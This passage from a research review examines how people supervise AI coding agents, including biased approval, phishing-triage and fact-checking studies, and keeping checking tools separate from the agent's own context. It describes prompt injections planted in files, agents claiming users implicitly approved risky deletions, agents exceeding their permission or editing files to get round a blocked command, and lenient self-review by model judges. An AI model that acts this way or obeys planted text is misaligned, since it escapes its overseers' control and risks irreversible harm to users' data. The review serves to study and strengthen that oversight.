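With the less accurate agent, the F1 score improved by 48% instead of 77%. The catch rate was 70% with the agent and 79% without it. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the difference at 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Even a threefold gain is large, but most of it doesn't come from advice. Bono compared analysts who saw the verdicts with those who saw only the agent's ordering, and estimates that removing harmless emails produced 83% of the headline gain in speed, while the verdicts and explanations produced the other 17%.

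### When the phishing agent was wrong

To see how analysts would handle the agent's mistakes, Bono changed some of its verdicts and gave the changed verdicts plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without help |
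|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

The agent's false warnings did little harm. Analysts who saw its verdicts spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than analysts without help, so they seem to have investigated the warnings instead of just accepting them. False reassurance did much more harm. Bono had told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about one in twenty "harmless" verdicts was wrong, but they still missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without help.

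Suppose the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, and analysts read the whole queue with its verdicts on the screen. They would catch 88% of the malicious emails the agent catches and 54% of those it misses, or about 81% overall (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%). The same calculation for analysts without help gives 82%. The verdicts therefore barely change the catch rate, because the losses when the agent is wrong offset the gains when it is right. However, they greatly reduce false alarms.

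Bono argues that analysts needn't see the emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it anyway. But the analysts still caught more than half of its wrong clearances, and hiding all the cleared emails would cut the catch rate from about 81% to about 70%. The hours saved may justify that drop for phishing reports, but they wouldn't for deleting tables that have no backup.

The 46% is a rough estimate because it comes from one email for each of 56 analysts. Bono also chose explanations that didn't obviously conflict with the emails, and the real agent's mistakes might be easier or harder to notice.

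### Reasons that make people agree

Bono's analysts saw verdicts and explanations together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) separated them in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for ideas with a social benefit. Their Harvard Business School working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes how 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should advance. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some saw its recommendations with written reasons.

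Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons on criteria that called for personal judgment, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Following the AI more often would be fine if it led to better decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes later work on the experiment, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. People who saw the reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's choices are also judgments,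 so these rejections are disagreements with experts rather than proven mistakes.

Reasons may be more useful when there is a fact to check them against. In the 2024 analysis, Lane and colleagues used screeners' mouse movements to measure effort. On objective criteria, people who spent more effort on a recommendation to reject an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. On subjective criteria, people who spent more effort were more likely to agree with the recommendation. These are correlations, since people chose how much effort to spend, but they suggest that a reviewer could test the claim "no code refers to this table", whereas a fluent argument that old invoices aren't worth keeping may simply persuade them.

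An explanation can also reveal that a recommendation is based on something unacceptable. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A reviewer who wants the agent's task finished may likewise leave an expandable panel of reasons closed.

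### Evidence without a verdict

The most direct comparison of different kinds of help is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups, which averaged 72 people each, and showed one group none of it.

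The experiment focused on 280 sentences about which the checker was unsure, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. Of all the kinds of help, only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved people's overall accuracy. When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw the quotations but not the verdict were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

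Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, the highest of any version. But when the checker was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than people without help, and overall they were no more accurate. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also misled people. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference either way.

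People without help could also search the web, so the benefit probably came from having relevant passages already picked out. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, which limited how far the checker's mistakes could distort them, although the checker could still have chosen unrepresentative passages.

Jain and colleagues then let the checker decide the sentences it was confident about and used the majority vote of several people with quotations to decide the other 280. This got 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. It is one of the few cases in which people improved on an AI that was better than them overall, and it worked because they handled only the sentences where they were stronger. But an approval prompt usually goes to one person, so an agent's reviewer wouldn't get the benefit of a vote.

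The advantage also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, people without help were considerably more accurate than before, and the quotations no longer improved results on the difficult sentences. Showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made workers less accurate overall. Help that suits new reviewers may become useless or harmful as they gain experience.

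### AI critics

An AI can point out possible flaws instead of giving evidence or a verdict. McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested this with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues also described a trade-off in which a critic that reports more of the real bugs tends to report more imaginary ones, much as a stricter action screener raises more false alarms.

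More recent AI critics check other material, including video. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five reviewers who checked AI-generated video advertisements with or without seeing the findings of AI judges. The majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were visible, while individual reviewers did so in an average of 26% of scenes when they were hidden. A majority vote and an average aren't directly comparable, and more marks aren't necessarily more accurate. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

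### Two opposing arguments

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found stronger consultants were more persuasive and so made judges less accurate. Consultants in such experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than an agent is likely to be wrong. But an approval prompt has the same structure as consultancy, because one model argues for one action.

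Later results for debate are modest. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In their own experiment, fact-checkers were equally accurate with two opposing analyses and with no help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong.

Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could question GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less towards the model's answer and, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, were more accurate on the questions it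 got wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Experts thought that for each of GPT-4's wrong answers, at least one of these points would lead a non-expert in the right direction.

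The list didn't help. Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. They could have scored 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave, so up to 16 hours of research per person didn't make them more accurate than simply deferring to it. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

These freelancers did worse with their research than Jain's fact-checkers did with selected quotations. This may be because the freelancers' topics were more specialised. But the freelancers had also read a complete argument for one answer before looking at any evidence, unlike the fact-checkers who saw only quotations.

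An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants probably answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. It may last longer for a reviewer of `invoices_old`, because a model with more general knowledge would still lack information about a script on a finance employee's laptop.

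### Proposals for supporting reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose about twenty remedies, from changes to the approval screen to changes in working hours. Their position paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested several of these ideas or similar ones. For instance, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some students had to give written reasons for accepting or rejecting each AI suggestion about their work.

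| Proposal | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's | In experiments by Buçinca and Swaroop with their colleagues, people followed less bad advice, but overall scores barely changed |
| Reviewers choose when to see the AI's output | Buçinca and colleagues found similar effects when people had to click for the advice |
| The screen asks what assumption an approval rests on | *Think Before You Accept* tested written justifications for writing suggestions |
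| Rules set out what the agent may do without asking | Yan's participants blocked less overreach with their own rules than when they judged every action |
| Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgment | Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Anthropic measured its testers this way, but not whether the practice improves their work |

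Mitchell and colleagues take the last idea further and propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error take a break, move to other work or retrain. They also recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, regular practice without AI, and rotation between tasks. For rotation, they cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy of how people monitor automation when tasks move between person and machine, so that proposal has at least some basis in research on older systems.

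Two of the proposals are new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, on the grounds that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other would track whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Training that rewards approval could cause this without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data. Reviewers could also learn to click for more information without reading it.

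Some remedies are worth trying even without experimental evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the person who reviews an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. This is a familiar precaution in accounting, though a programmer working alone with an agent can't follow it.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

For a question of fact, a tool should first show evidence that the reviewer can inspect. For `invoices_old`, this means the date of the last read, the account responsible and the time of the latest backup, each with a link to the original record. If the tool also has a verdict, it can show it after the reviewer has answered, at least for requests that could do serious harm.

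Bono's analysts were much more easily misled by reassurance than by warnings, so a "safe" label needs particular care. Instead of "safe to delete," the tool could state what it checked, such as "No reads in the past 60 days; older records unavailable," which gives the reviewer a chance to remember the quarterly script.

Where a tool is clearly better than reviewers at spotting a type of danger, it should block the action automatically instead of offering advice that a hurried person can dismiss. It can also put the riskiest requests at the front of the queue. Letting the tool remove requests from the queue saves more time, but nobody will catch the ones it wrongly clears.

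When a decision is a judgment call, such as whether to keep ten-year-old invoices, the tool has no verdict to withhold, but it could present the best case for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. Recchia's two-sided arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, which is useful when an agent favours one of two reasonable choices. If the reviewer stands to gain from approving, the case against approval should be on the main screen, because the lenders in Chan's study avoided explanations when money was at stake.

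## Keeping the decision aid separate from the agent's workflow

The easiest way to get a second opinion on deleting `invoices_old` is to ask for one inside the agent's own run. The reviewer types "are you sure nobody uses this?", or the software adds a step in which a model reads the conversation and rates the risk of the deletion. This takes little work to build, and the model can see the whole conversation, including everything that led the agent to propose the deletion.

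### What a tool picks up from the agent

The conversation is about clearing out unused data, so a tool that reads it is likely to assess whether `invoices_old` is clutter instead of checking what the table is for. The tool also repeats the agent's factual mistakes, since nothing in the conversation contradicts them.

The conversation may also contain a *prompt injection*, which is a command that an attacker hides in a file or web page an agent is likely to read. An example is a note that all tables ending in `_old` are cleared for deletion. The note could also mislead a checking tool that reads it.

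An agent might also argue for its own plan. In Anthropic's examples, an agent about to take a risky action writes that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. Either claim could lead a tool to let the action through.

Even without false or hostile text, a model tends to judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents the action as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code changes and computer actions. They compared how a model rated an action when the user presented it in a new conversation with how it rated the same action when it appeared in the model's own earlier output. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction if the code appeared in their own earlier output.

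The ratings also became less informative. When a model rated code fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failed one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated each fix in the same response that produced it. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and more room to reason did not reliably help. The layout of the conversation made the difference, so moving the action to a new conversation is a sensible first step.

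### What shared mistakes cost

The earlier calculation used a catch rate of 80% for the tool. The relevant rate is how often the tool catches harmful requests that the agent believes are harmless, since those are the ones that reach the reviewer. A tool that always agreed with the agent would be right about 98% of the deletion requests but catch none of the harmful ones.

Suppose the tool reads the agent's conversation and repeats the agent's mistake in three-quarters of the harmful cases. It catches 80% of the rest, so it catches 0.25 × 80% = 20% of all harmful cases. The false alarm rate is still 10%, and there is no backup.

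Of the 20 harmful requests in every 1,000, the tool now warns about 4 and clears 16. Refusing after a warning produces 98 wrong refusals, a loss of 98 × 30 = 2,940. Approving after a clear result produces a loss of 16 × 1,000 = 16,000. The total loss is 18,940, or 18.94 per request. Approving everything without the tool produces a loss of 20 per request, so consulting the tool reduces the loss by 1.06 per request instead of 13.06.

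| Share of the agent's mistakes that the tool adopts | Catch rate | Most that consulting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.06 |
| 25% | 60% | 9.06 |
| 50% | 40% | 5.06 |
| 75% | 20% | 1.06 |
| 82% or more | 14.4% or less | 0 |

A tool that shares the agent's view would probably raise fewer false alarms too. If the false-alarm rate fell in the same proportion, to 2.5%, consulting the tool would be worth about 3.27, a quarter of the original value.

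The reviewer may not know that the catch rate has fallen, because the screen looks the same whether the tool is separate or adopts the agent's mistakes. With a separate tool, 0.45% of the cleared requests are harmful. With a tool that adopts the agent's mistakes, 1.8% are harmful, barely below the 2% for requests that nobody has checked.

That misplaced trust can make the tool worse than having no tool. Suppose a harmful deletion costs 3,000. Without a tool, the reviewer should refuse every request, at a cost of 29.40 per request. A separate tool with an 80% catch rate would reduce this to 14.94. But a reviewer who thinks the tool with a 20% catch rate catches 80% will approve whatever it clears, at a cost of 50.94 per request.

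A company can measure the tool's real catch rate only by testing it on mistakes the company's own agent has made, with the same context the tool will have in use. Khullar and colleagues found that the leniency was weak or absent when models rated actions from another source. Testing a tool on a fixed set of examples from other sources can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be in use.

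### Fingerprint examiners and misleading context

Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because a fingerprint often reaches the examiner with a story about the suspect. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing.

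The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background. Four of the five changed their answer. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment tested only five people, and the hint was unusually strong. It also had no group that re-examined old prints without a hint, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another experiment, in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That result is probably a better guide to the effect of everyday background information. The effect isn't limited to fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies of confirmation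 bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower doesn't remove such biases and that experience can make them worse. The claim about experience fits poorly with the mammogram and brain-scan experiments, where the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But the claim about willpower matches the results for the examiners, who were clearly told to ignore the background and mostly failed. Telling a checking tool to disregard the agent's opinion may be just as ineffective, so it is safer not to show the tool that opinion.

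Some forensic procedures control the order in which examiners see information. In *linear sequential unmasking*, an examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner might read features of the suspect's print into a smudge. The examiner can revise the notes afterwards, but the procedure limits the changes. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* says the examiner should document each one.

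### A separate check, step by step

The same order works for an agent's request. For `invoices_old`, the steps could be:

1. State the question neutrally. A fixed template asks which accounts have read or changed the table in the past thirteen months and what the company would lose if it disappeared. Thirteen months is long enough to catch a job that runs once a year.
2. Fetch the evidence from its source. The tool has read-only access to the database's activity records, the backup system and the list of data owners. It leaves out the agent's own queries, which could make an abandoned table look busy.
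3. Withhold the agent's reasoning. The tool never receives it, and the reviewer's screen shows the command and the evidence without the description "Remove unused table".
4. Record the reviewer's first view. The reviewer chooses approve, refuse or unsure and gives a short reason.
5. Reveal the agent's case. The reviewer can then change the answer, and the software keeps both answers and the reason for the change.

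The agent shouldn't write the question put to the decision-support tool, even if the tool runs somewhere else. Anthropic describes a similar problem when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asks for looks fully authorised. If the agent asks a tool to "confirm that this unused table can go", the question passes the agent's conclusion on to the tool.

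Revealing the agent's case at the end matters because the agent may have information the tool couldn't find. For example, it may have read an agreement to retire the table. The reviewer can then open the agreement and check whether it covers `invoices_old`, which is a much narrower task than judging the agent's whole argument.

Forensic laboratories can also use an *evidence line-up*, in which the examiner has to pick out the right reference sample from among others known to be wrong. A tool could likewise receive six tables, including `invoices_old` and some known to be in use, without being told which one the agent wants to delete. If it reports no activity for a table that the company reads every day, its report on `invoices_old` can't be relied on either. This version is untested, but it would be easy to try.

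A reviewer who set the task and watched the agent search the code can't follow the whole procedure, because they have already seen the agent's conclusion. They can still use a separate tool, and for an irreversible deletion, a colleague who hasn't followed the work could make the initial judgment.

### Does it help to answer before seeing the AI?

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared two orders of human and machine judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw an AI's answers along with each image, while the other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise it.

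The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took about as long as the other group. They rarely changed a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion about the disagreement. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its answers immediately slightly improved the other group's diagnoses. The gain was small because that group also followed some of the AI's mistakes.

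Recording a first view therefore protects the reviewer from the agent's influence, but it may also make the reviewer ignore a good reason to change it. With `invoices_old`, ignoring such a reason is usually less serious, since wrongly sticking to a refusal only leaves some clutter on the disk. But wrongly sticking to an approval could lose the data, so the software might prompt the reviewer for a specific response whenever the agent's case or the tool's evidence contains a fact that conflicts with an approval.

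The order seemed to matter little for findings that threatened the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully regardless of the AI's output. If reviewers of agents do the same, the procedure will help most with requests that look routine, but reviewers can't apply it to all of them. It is better to choose requests by their stakes than by their appearance, so a deletion with no backup deserves the procedure even if the prompt looks routine.

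### What the tool should and shouldn't see

A separate tool still needs context. To assess a deletion and its effects, for example, it needs the user's request and facts about the database. The aim is to provide these without the agent's interpretation of them.

| Context | Pass it to the tool? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word | Yes | It sets the limits of the agent's permission |
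| The exact command and its target | Yes | A summary may leave out an effect |
| Standing rules on ownership and retention | Yes | The user may not repeat them in every request |
| Last reads, backups, live or test database | Yes, fresh from the source | The agent may have misread them |
| The agent's description, reasoning and confidence | No | They argue for the agent's conclusion |
| The agent's summary of the user's wishes | No | The original request is available |
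| Files and web pages the agent read | No, but fetch a relevant original | They may contain planted instructions |
| Earlier approvals | Only what the user approved, exactly | Approval of one deletion may not cover the next |

An expanded form of sequential unmasking also ranks the information that an examiner does need. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the examiner should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a deletion, the reviewer would see the access records before the opinion of a colleague who thinks the table is no longer used. Even the name `invoices_old` suggests that the table is obsolete. The tool can look the table up by its internal number, although the reviewer will need the name to remember what it is for.

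### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's automatic mode checks commands with a classifier that has much the same separation. In testing, the classifier stopped far more planted commands than Anthropic's 1,053 human testers did. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent issues and their contents). The software removes the agent's own prose and the results its tools return.

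Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the tool results because attackers can plant instructions there. The classifier often doesn't need the tool results. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier can detect without the page that the user never asked for this.

When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the test of *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond its permission. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Including the user's messages therefore reduces false alarms but causes a few more misses.

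The full system missed 17% of the dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Separation keeps the agent's arguments away from the classifier, but the classifier must still determine what a vague request permits. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

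More facts did help against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement.

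Results on prompt injection are harder to interpret. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in automatic mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without automatic mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Automatic mode also includes a separate scanner that warns the agent about suspicious tool results.

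The classifier blocks actions itself, so its error rates measure how well a separate check judges actions but not what a person would do with its verdict. In Bono's phishing study, analysts missed nearly half of the malicious emails that an AI had wrongly cleared. The results could therefore be quite different if the same classifier advised a person instead.

### When the missing context is the permission itself

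A tool given less information can miss something important. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the agent's permission unclear. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the actions it checked that exceeded those limits, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The overall miss rate was higher, at 81%, because edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier. When the usual cleanup command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

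These numbers are much worse than Anthropic's because the requests were chosen to be ambiguous. They still suggest that a separated check may fail on a request like "remove whatever nobody uses", which is ambiguous in the same way.

Showing the classifier everything wouldn't have solved this. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Their checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. For 132 of those 143 actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

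Yang and colleagues then had nine models judge the recorded actions again with different amounts of information. They also added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which person's files the agent could delete. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved.

| What the checker saw | Original request | Request with its limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
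| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about each target | 59% | 1% |

Facts about the target became useful once the checker had a rule to apply them to. If the user has written "only tables that engineering owns", the checker can conclude that the agent shouldn't delete `invoices_old` because it belongs to finance, whereas ownership is irrelevant if the agent may delete any unused table. The sentence about limits also reduced false alarms from 25% to 9% when the checker saw only the request and commands.

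Using a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the software prompted it for a reasoned judgment, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed an action outside its permission. Those sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they contained every relevant rule, whereas real users will forget some. Even so, stating the limits may prevent more harm than any check.

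Anthropic's decision to remove tool results doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that they help. Anthropic tested them together with the agent's prose, so either could have caused the decline, and Yang and colleagues didn't test planted instructions. A tool that fetches its own facts can get most of the benefit with less risk. It should return fixed fields, such as a date and an account name, because free text in a database can contain planted instructions too.

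Forensic scientists have had a similar argument. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the persistent claim that examiners make better decisions when they know more about a case. Bill Thompson tested this claim with a mathematical model of the decision and found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information makes an examiner accept a weaker match.

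Information that does bear on guilt, such as a confession, can count twice if it influences the fingerprint examiner, because the jury will hear it too. The agent's search of the code could count twice in the same way. The reviewer will see it when the software reveals the agent's case, and if the tool has already relied on it, the reviewer may mistake one incomplete search for two independent findings.

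### Why a fresh session is only partly independent

A new session of the same model doesn't contain the agent's conversation, but the model's training is the same. If the model tends to treat anything with a name ending in `_old` as abandoned, it will probably do so in the new session too.

Experiments on fresh sessions have mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, while single reviews in the session that produced the work found 28.3%. The fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could be due to chance. Fresh reviews had a clear advantage only over a second review in the original session. An earlier version of the paper reported a wider advantage, which disappeared when Song tested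 all the runs and excluded one with unreliable records.

Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a new conversation than Song did, perhaps because they gave the models a different task. Song's reviewers had to list faults, which may make a model critical whether or not the conversation is new. Khullar's models had to rate an action or approve it, which leaves more room for leniency and is closer to what happens when an agent asks for permission.

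A different model can find errors that the first one misses. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one fresh review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But that pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

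Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, and about 7 points more often in a larger set of 349 models. Switching to another supplier therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and designs.

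*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers.

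Both studies used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's strongest models share even more of their mistakes. However, exam questions give every model the same information, while a checking tool can be given information the agent didn't have. The agent was wrong about `invoices_old` because its search missed the script on a finance employee's laptop. Any model that sees only the results of that search is likely to repeat the mistake, whichever company built the model. The agent's own model could find the finance team's login if it were given the database's access records in a fresh session. For a question of fact, a new source of evidence is likely to help more than a new model.

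A judgment call may have no such source. If the question is whether ten-year-old invoices are worth keeping, two models could give the same answer because they were trained similarly, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what the company should want.

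## Data from AI agents in everyday use

People who supervise agents at work have real code and customers at stake, unlike most participants in experiments. Software logs of what these people click cover far more decisions than any experiment could, but they rarely show whether a decision was right or what the person had read before making it.

Much of the published data comes from Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

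### What a 97% approval rate can show

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, as in the deletion example, and two reviewers each approve 97% of requests. One reads every request and refuses all 20 harmful ones, plus another 10 as a matter of taste. The other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops fewer than one of the harmful requests.

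Dangerous actions seem to be rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 355,942 actions from real coding sessions. Only 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share among permission prompts is presumably higher, because agents can usually read files and take other harmless steps without asking. Even so, a programmer who refused one prompt in ten would probably be refusing mostly good actions.

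The experiment in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands is much better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate in everyday use, because Anthropic knew the right answer, which logs of ordinary work don't record. The logs could still provide better clues than the approval rate, such as how many seconds people took to decide and whether they refused more often when the stakes were higher.

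Developers also check work after they have approved it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 18,000 coding sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code exchanges analysed. Only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the projects' saved versions. Someone who approves nearly every edit may therefore still be supervising the work, provided the edits are easy to undo.

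### Prompts that never appear

The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

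Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A user with the second kind of rule has, in effect, already approved deleting `invoices_old`, provided the agent does it from a Python script.

Switching prompts off can be reasonable when the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The 25% figure doesn't separate these sessions from ones with access to a live database. But the missing prompts make the approval rate harder to interpret. The rate no longer includes the people who found prompts least useful, and rules that let routine commands through should leave a riskier mix for everyone else to review. If users were reading the remaining commands closely, one might expect them to refuse more than 3%.

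### Why people refuse plans more often

Users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of single prompts. Anthropic treats this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users examined each step no more closely than a single prompt, and had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each one, they would still reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>).

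Rejecting a plan can also be milder than refusing a command. A user who likes most of a plan may send it back with one change, while refusing a command usually means that the agent shouldn't run it. It is also easiest to change course at the planning stage, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

People may also be better at judging plans than individual commands. Whether to remove every table that no code refers to depends on what the company wants, which the user often knows better than the agent does. Judging a long command takes technical knowledge that the user may lack. Plans also tend to arrive at the start of a task, when the user is still thinking about it, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts something else.

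The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test whether people catch more in plans by planting the same harmful step in some plans and some single prompts. Until someone does, the 39% mainly shows that users who approve almost every command still sometimes disagree with the agent.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

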